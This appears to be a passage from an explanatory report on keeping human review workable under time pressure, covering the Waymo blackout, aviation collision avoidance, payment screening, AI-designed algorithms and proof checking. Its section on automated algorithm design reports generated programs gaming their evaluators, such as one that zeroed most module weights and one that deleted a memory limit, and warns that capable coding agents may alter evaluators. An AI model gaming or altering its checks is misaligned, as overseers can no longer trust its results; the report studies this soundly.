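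If the rest of the day is quiet, the team receives 44,400 requests in 24 hours, and the average wait is 16 seconds. A manager who sees only that average would conclude that the team comfortably meets its 30-second target.

Extra staff can keep every wait within 30 seconds only if they are already at work when the surge begins. The team would need to answer about 88 requests a minute throughout the surge, and would be busy only about a third of the time for the rest of the day. If the company instead calls in reinforcements who double the team's capacity at minute 10, the longest wait falls from 10 minutes to 3 minutes 20 seconds, but new requests still miss the deadline from minute 1 to minute 18.

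The order of service also affects how many requests get an answer in time. Because the team takes the oldest request first, it spends nearly the whole surge on requests that are already late, and only the 90 that arrive in the first minute are answered in time. If the team dropped every request older than 30 seconds, it could answer about 1,200 of the surge's 1,800 requests in time, and the queue would recover almost as soon as demand fell. The other 600 would get no answer, so the machines that sent them would need a safe fallback. Where harm builds up, the team can't drop old requests and has to put the most harmful ones first.

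Reducing the number of requests that need a person works as well as adding staff. If the machines could handle a third of the surge's requests themselves, 60 a minute would reach the staff and no backlog would form. Without that reduction, the company would need 50% more staff to get the same result.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that a car that makes this request waits until an agent has dealt with it, so this decision was subject to human-in-the-loop validation with no time limit.

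Waymo detected dark signals from noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them through the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or recalling them to their depots.

During the day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so most crossings went well. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. Some cars stopped more than once, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in several news reports is too high. Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary traffic and other drivers'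 erratic behaviour. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the stops obstructed emergency crews and public transport. An ambulance crew dispatched at 5:14 p.m. came across a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a unit on its way to a fire in Chinatown. Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

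The people answering Waymo's hotline were themselves a bottleneck. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of which they spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers on hold with Waymo couldn't answer calls from the public, and the city's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day.

Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that busy staff left many others unreported. It concedes that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

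Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A backlog outlasts the surge that caused it, as in the worked example, and cars heading to a depot still had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

### Why seventy agents could be enough on most days

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That can be enough if the cars run into trouble independently of each other. Suppose each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The fleet then makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 agents busy. If a power cut made 800 of those cars ask every five minutes, the total would rise to about 197 requests a minute and occupy 98 agents. These request rates are invented, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles ask for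 help.

A car that can't move may also block others, which then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images of the event. He suggests that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. He also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests added to the delays caused by the shortage of agents. Waymo has confirmed the backlog but not that explanation.

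Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had waited because they wanted riders to reach their destinations and because the power company's estimates for restoring supply had been too optimistic. Both are understandable reasons for a short delay, but they show how hard it is to improvise a fallback while the queue is growing.

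Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The company has since said it is refining them to match its current scale. It hasn't published how often an agent told a car not to cross, so outsiders can't compare the mistakes the checks prevented with the delays they caused.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when such requests suddenly increase. The surge example suggests that the alert will help only if staff can reduce demand within minutes of receiving it.

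At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a manager couldn't say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo had given its hotline staff more training and created a form of triage for operational problems. It declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

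Waymo wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that an agent's advice reaches the car on average "a matter of seconds" after the request, including the time the agent needs to review the case. It added that the car's software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. Both statements are plausible for an ordinary day, but neither gives the share of requests that wait longer than 30 seconds or two minutes, which would show whether the cars could cope with another blackout.

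California requires autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, but it has set no deadline for answering the cars' own requests. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes the 30-second rule and another that lets emergency officials send electronic orders to clear an area. The state adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). An order to clear an area suits a surge better than separate phone calls because it covers many cars at once.

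Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars couldn't navigate flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Slow remote answers may have had nothing to do with it. But a remedy designed for dark traffic lights doesn't help with floods, and the next event that affects many cars at once may be different from both.

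### A check while the patient lies on the table

Some systems meet tight time limits by keeping the reviewer in the room. Radiotherapy usually follows a plan that clinicians approved days or weeks earlier, but a patient's organs shift from day to day. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the machine takes a new scan while the patient lies on the treatment table. Software outlines the tumour and nearby organs and calculates a new plan. Clinicians correct the outlines and approve the plan before the beam goes on.

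The patient's bladder keeps filling while a person reviews the treatment plan, so a plan based on the scan becomes less accurate with every minute. A more careful check takes longer and can therefore make the treatment worse.

In *Varian ethos online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* (2022), Byrne and colleagues found that correcting the software's outlines, replanning and verifying the result took 19 minutes on average. Clinicians left only 11% of the software's outlines of key organs unchanged, though most corrections were minor. They preferred the new plan to the original in 95% of sessions.

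The review works at this speed because there is almost no queue. The staff have one patient and already know the case. They also have a good fallback, since they can use the original plan if the new one looks wrong or takes too long.

This reduces the number of patients the hospital can treat. If an ordinary session takes 15 minutes and the adaptive steps add 19, a machine that could treat 32 patients in an eight-hour day can treat only 14. A robotaxi company could eliminate its queue by giving every car its own agent, but it would then pay as many people as if it employed drivers.

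### When an instruction leaves five seconds

Aircraft collision avoidance leaves no time for human review. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate opposite manoeuvres, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. One crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The designers assume that a pilot begins to respond within about five seconds.

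A pilot still flies the manoeuvre but has little to decide. The rules require pilots to follow the instruction, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

On the night of 1 July 2002, the rules were less clear about whether pilots should follow a controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working at two stations and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS command to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller while the Boeing's followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided,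 killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigators found in their 2004 report that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the international rules for pilots, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. By then, the UN's aviation agency had stated explicitly that the TCAS instruction comes first.

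The controller's instruction would have worked without TCAS, and TCAS would have worked if both crews had obeyed it. He didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the crews. A person who overrules one machine in a coordinated pair can make matters worse even with a sensible decision, because the other machine's response depends on the first one's being carried out.

A rule of this kind still depends on human judgement, but people make those judgements before the flight, when there is time. Engineers designed and tested the manoeuvres over many years, and regulators approved them.

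### Ten seconds for a payment

European law similarly moved a human check out of the time-critical part of a payment. Under Regulation (EU) 2024/886, an instant payment in euros has to reach the recipient's account within 10 seconds, at any hour. Banks also have to make sure they don't send money to people under EU sanctions. Many used to compare the names on each payment with the sanctions list and, if they found a close match, hold the payment until an analyst had looked at it.

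Most such matches are false alarms, for example because a customer shares a name with someone on the list. An analyst can't investigate a match within 10 seconds, so a bank that screened each instant payment would have to reject many legitimate ones.

The regulation therefore requires banks to screen their customers instead of their payments. They must check all customers at least once a day, and immediately after any new EU asset freeze takes effect. They may not repeat that check during a payment. An analyst who finds that a customer only shares a name with a sanctioned person can settle the matter once, instead of every time the customer pays a bill.

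Under the new rule, each bank relies on the other to have screened its own customers properly, and an error affects every payment a customer makes until somebody finds it. The rule also covers only the EU's own asset freezes, so banks still have to run fraud checks within the 10 seconds. But the sanctions check no longer has to meet that deadline, so analysts can do it at a reasonable pace.

### What should happen when nobody answers?

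An engineer who can't guarantee a timely answer has four main designs to choose from.

| Design | While nobody answers | Suits cases where | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The machine holds its position | Standing still does no harm | The queue becomes a blockage |
| Proceed by default | The output takes effect at the deadline | Delay does more harm than a typical error | Checking disappears when it is busiest |
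| Act now, reverse later | The output is already in effect | Someone can undo it cheaply | The reviewer comes too late |
| Approve in advance | The machine follows an approved rule | People can foresee the cases | A case falls outside the rule |

Waymo's cars stopped and waited for a person. Proceeding by default would have kept them moving, but without a human check on the evening when conditions were strangest. TCAS, the payment rules and a hospital that falls back on the original treatment plan all rely on approval given in advance.

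In *SARC*, a design for controlling AI agents that act through software tools, Besanson (2026) argues against letting an action proceed by default when no human has answered. If actions go ahead whenever the human operators are too busy to respond, the requirement to ask them has no effect under load. SARC therefore treats a lack of response as a refusal.

The paper's example is an AI agent that places purchase orders. The system suspends any order of €50,000 or more and sends it to a manager, who can approve, reject or change it. If no one answers within 600 seconds, the system refuses the order. The agent's software also rechecks any order that a manager has changed.

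Besanson calls those 600 seconds the reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo an action without mounting costs. If the average wait for a manager is longer than the window, human oversight is only nominal. The company then has to add managers, block such orders outright or refuse them when nobody is free. He also suggests giving the agent the rules while it plans, so that it proposes fewer orders that need approval. Under heavy load, halving the requests can help more than hiring managers, and Waymo's blackout maps follow the same reasoning.

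While an order is waiting for approval, there is nothing to undo, and the latency budget limits the wait, perhaps because the supplier's offer expires. The reversibility window matters once an action has taken effect. If a parcel company sends a van to the wrong district, a dispatcher can turn it around in the first ten minutes for the price of some fuel. After an hour, the van has missed its own deliveries. If a system acts first and relies on a person to reverse its mistakes, the whole human response, including the reversal itself, has to fit into those ten minutes.

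Comparing the window with the average wait is also too lenient a test, because some requests wait much longer than average. In the queue of ten reviewers, where the average wait is 2 minutes, 5.5% of requests would still time out with a 10-minute window. SARC would refuse all of them by default, so no unchecked order would get through. But most of those orders would probably be fine, and the company would reject them only because its managers were busy.

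### Why stopping isn't always safe

Refusing a purchase order is usually safe because nothing changes if nobody places it. But a car in a junction still blocks other people if the system refuses it permission to cross. On 20 December, an unanswered request had the same effect as a refusal and held up an ambulance.

Engineers call the state a self-driving vehicle should reach when it can't continue a "minimal risk condition." Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't be classified under the standard as a vehicle that can manage on its own.

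Several companies describe better fallbacks. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. On the night of the power cut, however, the cars were apparently still connected but waiting in a long queue. To the ambulance crew, an agent who was busy for half an hour was no different from a lost connection. A timer would have covered both cases by making a car look for somewhere to park after 30 seconds without an answer.

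Pulling over requires free space at the kerb, which hundreds of cars can't all find in a gridlocked district. It also assumes the car can get there without guidance, as the senator's report points out. Stopping a radiotherapy session halfway leaves the patient with part of a dose, and an airliner can't stop in flight.

In an emergency, the fallback also handles far more cases than its name suggests. In the surge example, 2,280 of the 2,400 requests missed their deadline, and a machine with a 30-second timer would have used its fallback for each one. A company that tests its cars mainly when people are answering promptly has barely tested how the cars will behave in a blackout.

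## Can experts approve a method once instead of every output?

Airliners can avoid a collision within seconds because people approved the manoeuvres years earlier. Approving a method in advance also saves expert time when decisions aren't urgent. For example, a scheduling rule can run many times after experts approve it once.

### What one approval costs per use

If an expert spends 40 hours checking a dispatch rule that then runs a million times, the review takes about 0.14 seconds of expert time per use. Spending ten minutes checking each dispatch instead would take about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Approving the rule takes less expert time once it has run more than 240 times.

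But if the expert misses a flaw, it can cause many errors. Suppose a flaw in the rule spoils 1,000 of a million dispatches. Reviewers who checked every dispatch and caught 60% of the faults would miss 400. An expert with a 90% chance of finding the flaw in the rule would let through only 100 on average, but the actual number would be either zero or 1,000. A single approval can therefore cause fewer errors on average but still risk much larger losses.

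The average cost per use is

(H × w) ÷ N + q × s × K

where H is the hours of checking, w the hourly cost, N the number of uses, q the probability of missing the flaw, s the share of uses it affects and K the harm each time. More uses shrink the first term but not the second. With an hourly cost of €100 and harm of €20 per spoiled dispatch, the 40-hour check costs €4,000, and the expected harm over a million uses is €2,000. Another 40 hours that halved the chance of missing the flaw would save only €1,000. Over ten million uses the extra hours would save €10,000, so the more often a rule will run, the more checking it deserves.

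Finding the flaw early also helps. If someone notices it after 10,000 uses, about ten dispatches have gone wrong, and fixing it once protects all later dispatches.

### How a language model designs a rule

In automated algorithm design, a language model proposes methods and a program called an evaluator scores them. An early example is online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and have to go into as few equal-sized bins as possible. A packing rule scores each bin, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Best fit, a well-known rule written by people, gives the highest score to the fullest bin that still has room for the item.

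In *Evolution of Heuristics*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 20 such rules, each with a short description. The evaluator ran every rule on five test problems of 5,000 items and compared the number of bins used with a theoretical minimum. The model then combined, altered or simplified the better rules to produce up to 100 new ones, and the program kept the best 20. After 20 rounds, or about 2,000 candidates, the winning rule used fewer bins than best fit. FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, usually needed millions of candidates.

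Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies the same loop to whole programs. Testing a single candidate can take about 100 hours of computing time, according to the technical paper *AlphaEvolve*. A year later, the company's progress report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that used to take people months.

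Other companies can now use AlphaEvolve too. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, explains that customers supply a starting algorithm and decide how to score the alternatives. One early user, the warehouse operator FM Logistic, ran several experiments with hundreds of candidates each and made its routes 10.4% more efficient, according to Google Cloud.

Researchers automated more of the process in late 2026. In *HEMO* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models also rewrite parts of the search procedure, such as the rule for choosing which earlier candidates to build on. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) combines teams of AI agents with machine-checked proof.

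### What the expert looks for

One of AlphaEvolve's rules is short enough to show what a check involves. In Google's data centres, a program called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors still have room, that processing capacity goes to waste. AlphaEvolve's rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m ÷ c + c ÷ m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the same for memory. The last two terms add up to the least when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up both resources at the same rate. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 50% of the memory scores −5.8, so the job goes to the first.

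An expert can understand this formula in minutes, which is rarely possible with a neural network. *AlphaEvolve* gives readability as one reason Google used this method instead of deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a network to make the choice.

A readable rule also makes hidden assumptions easier to spot. This formula divides by m, so it fails if a job requests no memory, and the expert has to find out whether any real job does. The expert should also try rare inputs. If a job needs hardly any memory, c ÷ m becomes so large that it outweighs everything else in the score, and a simulator can show where such jobs end up.

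Experts also have to check the scoring, because the search favors high-scoring designs whether or not they are useful. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program meant to spread work evenly over the many modules of an AI model. An evolved version achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the modules no weight. In another case, the language model deleted the variable that limited the use of a graphics chip's memory. Experts can notice a missing limit by reading the code, but not from the scores alone.

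Some designs are hard to judge even when they are readable, because a design that surprises an expert may be a discovery or a mistake. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called one of AlphaEvolve's circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next chips. Engineers can check a circuit by verifying that it computes the same results as the old one, but no comparable test can show that a scheduling rule works well in all conditions.

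Researchers have put more effort into generating methods than into checking them. Of the 103 studies in Da Ros and colleagues' review of language models for combinatorial optimisation, 64 used the models for solution methods and only 9 for validation. The count covers only validation by language models, so people may have checked the results in other studies. But Da Ros and colleagues also note that validation often requires domain experts to go over models and solutions repeatedly, which is the work they have least time for.

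### How Google vetted AlphaEvolve's designs

*AlphaEvolve* describes the checks on four designs.

| Design | Tests | Experts' part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Simulator with past workloads, then with recent ones kept out of the search | Not stated | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| Rule for dividing up large matrix multiplications | Timing on real chips, with half of the cases held back | Not stated | 23% faster on average |
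| Arithmetic circuit for a chip | Verification that it still works correctly | Chip designers confirmed the change | Removes unnecessary bits |
| Low-level code for graphics chips | Comparison with the original on random inputs | Experts confirmed it for all possible inputs | 32% faster |

Experts confirmed the two designs in which a mistake could produce wrong answers. The other two could do less damage because Google had restricted what they control. Borg first finds the machines that are free and able to run a job, and the generated rule only ranks them. A bad ranking wastes capacity but can't send a job to a machine too small for it. Similarly, the rule for matrix multiplication affects speed but not the result.

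After the simulations, Google used the scheduling rule in all its data centres, and new measurements confirmed the gain. According to Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025. The work of checking it was therefore spread over a very large number of uses.

These are Google's own accounts, and they leave out how many hours the checks took and how many designs failed. An average gain of 0.7% doesn't show whether some kinds of job now wait longer. The 2026 progress report lists many more applications, from electricity grids to DNA sequencing, without explaining how anyone vetted them before use.

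### Good on average, bad on some inputs

A method with a good average score can still do very badly in a few cases. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) studied a rule that Microsoft uses to route data through its network in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*. The rule sends small flows along their shortest paths, then finds the best routes for the large ones. It works badly when a few large flows share a bottleneck with many small ones, because the small flows have already taken the capacity. Such traffic is uncommon, but earlier research found that it can reduce performance by 30%.

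The researchers compared two ways of improving the rule. FunSearch scored new rules on sample inputs in the usual way. Their own system, Robusta, used traffic patterns on which the original rule did badly and gave the language model an explanation of why the rule had failed. The model then wrote a separate rule for each of five kinds of pattern. The researchers measured how far each system's results fell short of the best possible routing on 1,500 patterns that neither system had used before.

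FunSearch's worst shortfall was 14% of the original rule's, and Robusta's was 0.5%. If the original rule lost 30 units of traffic in its worst case, FunSearch's would lose about 4 and Robusta's 0.15. An expert might reasonably have approved FunSearch's rule because it was far better than the one in use, without learning that a rule with a worst shortfall 28 times smaller was possible.

Even Robusta's result may be too optimistic. Karimi and colleagues searched for patterns that were hard for the original rule but didn't repeat the search for the new rules, which may have weaknesses of their own. The network was also small, with 20 nodes. In a separate test, they applied a rule designed on a smaller network to one with 196 nodes. Its worst shortfall there was 27%, compared with 46% for the original rule. That is a clear improvement, but an expert who had approved the rule after seeing it only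 on the smaller network would have badly underestimated its worst shortfall.

### When the work changes after approval

The work can change after a rule has passed every test. The parcel company might approve a dispatch rule in spring, when most parcels are small, and gain a furniture shop as a customer in autumn. Because the rule itself hasn't changed, nothing prompts a new review.

Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026), in *RAISE*, measured how much this can matter in bin packing. They reran the *Evolution of Heuristics* method with a newer language model and five training problems, then tested the winning rule on items with sizes drawn from five other distributions. The table shows how many more bins than the theoretical minimum each rule used on problems with 5,000 items.

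| Distribution of item sizes | Best fit | Evolution of Heuristics | RAISE, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.7% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| Normal | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Lognormal | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exponential | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| Triangular | 3.0% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Average | 1.9% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The generated rule did worse than best fit on four of the five distributions, and on average it wasted about two and a half times as many bins. A company that had replaced best fit because of the training results would have been worse off, even though the generated rule was running exactly as approved.

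RAISE is meant to prevent this by making the tests harder during the search. Every five rounds, a separate program looks for item sizes that the current best rule handles badly, within a set distance of the training data, and adds them to the tests. Of the four distances that Liu and colleagues tried, two produced rules that beat best fit on average and two produced rules that did worse, and a company wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, go further by using language models to improve both the programs that generate test problems and the rules that solve them. Their rules performed better on unfamiliar problems than rules developed with a fixed set of tests.

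### Who takes over outside the approved range?

Better tests can't cover everything that might happen later, so a company can approve a rule only for stated conditions and have software enforce those conditions. Engineers call this runtime assurance. The parcel company could use it as follows.

1. The expert writes down the operating range, meaning the conditions that the tests covered, in terms a program can measure. This might be up to 200 vans, no parcel over 30 kilograms and travel times at most 50% above normal.
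2. Before each dispatch, a monitor compares current conditions with that range. It also checks the proposed dispatch against fixed limits, such as the van's maximum load.
3. If either check fails, a simple trusted controller takes over. Here it could be the company's old rule, which sends each van to the nearest parcel that fits.
4. The generated rule resumes only after conditions have stayed within the range for 15 minutes, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.
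5. Some events send the rule back to the expert. The company might choose takeovers in more than 1% of a week's dispatches, a serious complaint, or any change to the vans or the mapping software.

The expert then has to trust the monitor and the simple controller, which are much easier to check than the generated rule. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main flight controller designed for that aircraft and a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747, which engineers knew well from long service.

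In a moving machine, the simple controller has to take over while it can still recover. An aircraft's monitor must act while there is enough height left to pull up, so the approved range has to end well before the danger begins. But if the range is too narrow, the simple controller is in control most of the time and the company gains little from the better rule.

The simple controller doesn't always perform worse. In the bin-packing tests, switching to best fit when the item sizes changed would have reduced waste on four of the five distributions. If a program can predict the results in advance, a company may not need to define a range. Karimi and colleagues suggest running several routing rules in parallel and using whichever gives the best result.

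A monitor detects only what somebody thought to measure. If a pharmacy became a customer, the parcel company could start delivering insulin without any change in the number of vans or the weight of the parcels. Someone still has to review past outputs to find such problems. If reviewers check a random 1% of dispatches, their sample will include, on average, one of every 100 bad ones. Checking a larger share of dispatches for new customers would probably reveal the insulin problem sooner.

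### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to medical devices that contain AI. A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to submit it for review again, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. A law passed in December 2022 lets the company instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application.

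The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the changes the company intends to make. The second, the modification protocol, sets out the data, tests, pass marks and release procedure for each change. The third assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

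For software that marks possible lung tumours on scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 90% of the tumours in a separate set of scans, with no more false alarms than before. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. Extending the software to liver tumours would need a new submission because it would change what the device is for.

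One FDA review can thus cover many updates, but the company's experts still have to gather suitable scans and judge the results each time, so the plan reduces the FDA's backlog more than the company's. The tests can also become less reliable if the company uses the same scans to decide on every update, because it may end up with software that works better on those scans than on new patients.

### Does a new design every day bring the queue back?

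The time spent checking a method can be spread over many outputs only if the method stays in use. A million dispatches a year is about 2,700 a day. If the company replaced its rule every day and spent 40 hours checking each new one, the check would take about 53 seconds of expert time per dispatch instead of 0.14, and it would occupy five full-time experts. Expert review would again be the bottleneck, because each new method would have to wait for approval.

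Generators can produce enough designs for a company to keep replacing its approved rule. Zhu and colleagues note that a single run may yield hundreds or thousands of candidates. But the evaluator discards nearly all of them, and the company decides how often to replace a working rule. If a new rule would save €50 a day more than the current one, the company needs 80 days to recover the €4,000 spent checking it. Replacing the new rule after a week would lose money, however many better candidates the generator had found by then.

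Approving a method once saves less work when every problem needs its own method. *Advancing Automated Algorithm Design via Evolutionary Stagewise Design with LLMs* (Lu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) looks at chip placement, which decides where the parts of a chip go. It argues that chips differ so much that a method designed for one may not suit the next, so it generates a tailored algorithm for each. If an algorithm will run on only one chip, experts save nothing by approving it first and may as well check the finished layout.

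A company could also approve the acceptance tests once and then use any design that passes them, much as the FDA's plans allow. This removes the daily review, but everything then depends on the tests, and good tests take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts using AlphaEvolve who spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and working out how to guide the search towards valid solutions.

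Such an approval remains valid when the generator changes, provided the generator can't alter the tests. That matters for systems like HEMO, which rewrite their own search procedure. However, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the risk of cheating is greatest with AI agents capable enough to inspect and modify the evaluator. In that paper, a second AI agent reads each candidate and excludes those that exploit the scoring. A more capable generator may also find loopholes that an earlier one missed, so a company that switches to a stronger model should review its tests again, even if the tests haven't changed.

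## What can automatic checkers and AI reviewers take over, and what do they miss?

Passing an acceptance test means different things depending on the checker. A proof checker accepts an output only if the stated property holds in every possible case. An AI reviewer's approval guarantees nothing, though it may be useful evidence.

| Checker | What acceptance guarantees | Typical speed | What a person still has to do |
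|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property holds in every case | Seconds for a short program | Confirm that the statement says what people meant |
| Constraint solver or rule checker | The output meets every rule it was given | A millisecond to ten seconds | Find the rules nobody wrote down |
| Simulator | The output works under the simulated conditions | Seconds to days | Judge whether the simulation resembles reality |
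| Test suite | The output is right on the tested cases | Seconds to hours | Look for untested cases and poor quality |
| AI reviewer | Nothing | A few seconds | Settle objections and find what the AI missed |

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) recommend starting with exact checks that take little compute. They study argument graphs, diagrams of which statements in a text support or attack others. A simple program would check every graph for missing or broken parts, and a solver would check the logic of those that pass. An AI reviewer would handle only questions that no exact checker can decide, and people would handle whatever the AI can't settle.

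### Hard to find, easy to check

Automatic checking saves the most work when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. A computer might need hours to find a schedule for 200 vans, but confirming that the schedule respects every weight limit and delivery window takes only additions and comparisons.

Confirming that no shorter schedule exists is much harder, because it requires ruling out every schedule that nobody has tried. A solver can sometimes prove a lower limit on the distance. If it proves that every valid schedule needs at least 4,000 kilometres and the proposed one needs 4,100, the company knows that its schedule is at most 2.5% longer than the shortest possible one.

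The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions.

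A computer algebra program can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, so nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it searched. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

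### Proofs that a program can check

Other results have no quick test. One example is the statement VP ≠ VNP, which implies that, over ordinary numbers, no method can calculate the permanent of a matrix with only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The permanent is a sum of products, each with one entry from every row and column. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs changed, and computers can calculate it quickly. Trying methods one by one can't establish that VP ≠ VNP, because there are infinitely many to rule out.

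On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Both come with versions for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A Lean proof spells out every definition and step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, regardless of how long the proof is or who wrote it.

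Earlier that month, an AI system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on most random inputs. Lean certified this proof too. Aaronson adds in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have read and understood it. Lean had already checked the logic, but the experts' reading helps mathematicians use the ideas elsewhere.

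The essential human task is to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. For VP ≠ VNP, someone has to read the definition of a method for calculating the permanent. If the definition accidentally prevented a method from reusing intermediate results, Lean would accept a proof of a much weaker theorem. Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. The reader also has to check the unproved assumptions the proof uses, which Lean can list. These checks usually take far less work than checking the proof, but they require someone who knows the subject.

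The kernel itself could contain an error. Bąba and Chudziak point out that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through.

A less rigorous check can run while a model is still working. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that picks out equations as a language model writes them and compares the two sides numerically. If the sides differ, the program alerts the model, which tries the step again. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds of processor time. On 2,700 mathematics problems, the program raised the accuracy of three fairly small models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. It can't detect a misread problem or a bad strategy, because every equation may still be correct.

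### Who writes the specification?

Programmers can use proof checkers too. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer states what must be true before the code runs (the precondition) and what must be true afterwards (the postcondition). The verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. Writing these conditions takes expertise that few programmers have.

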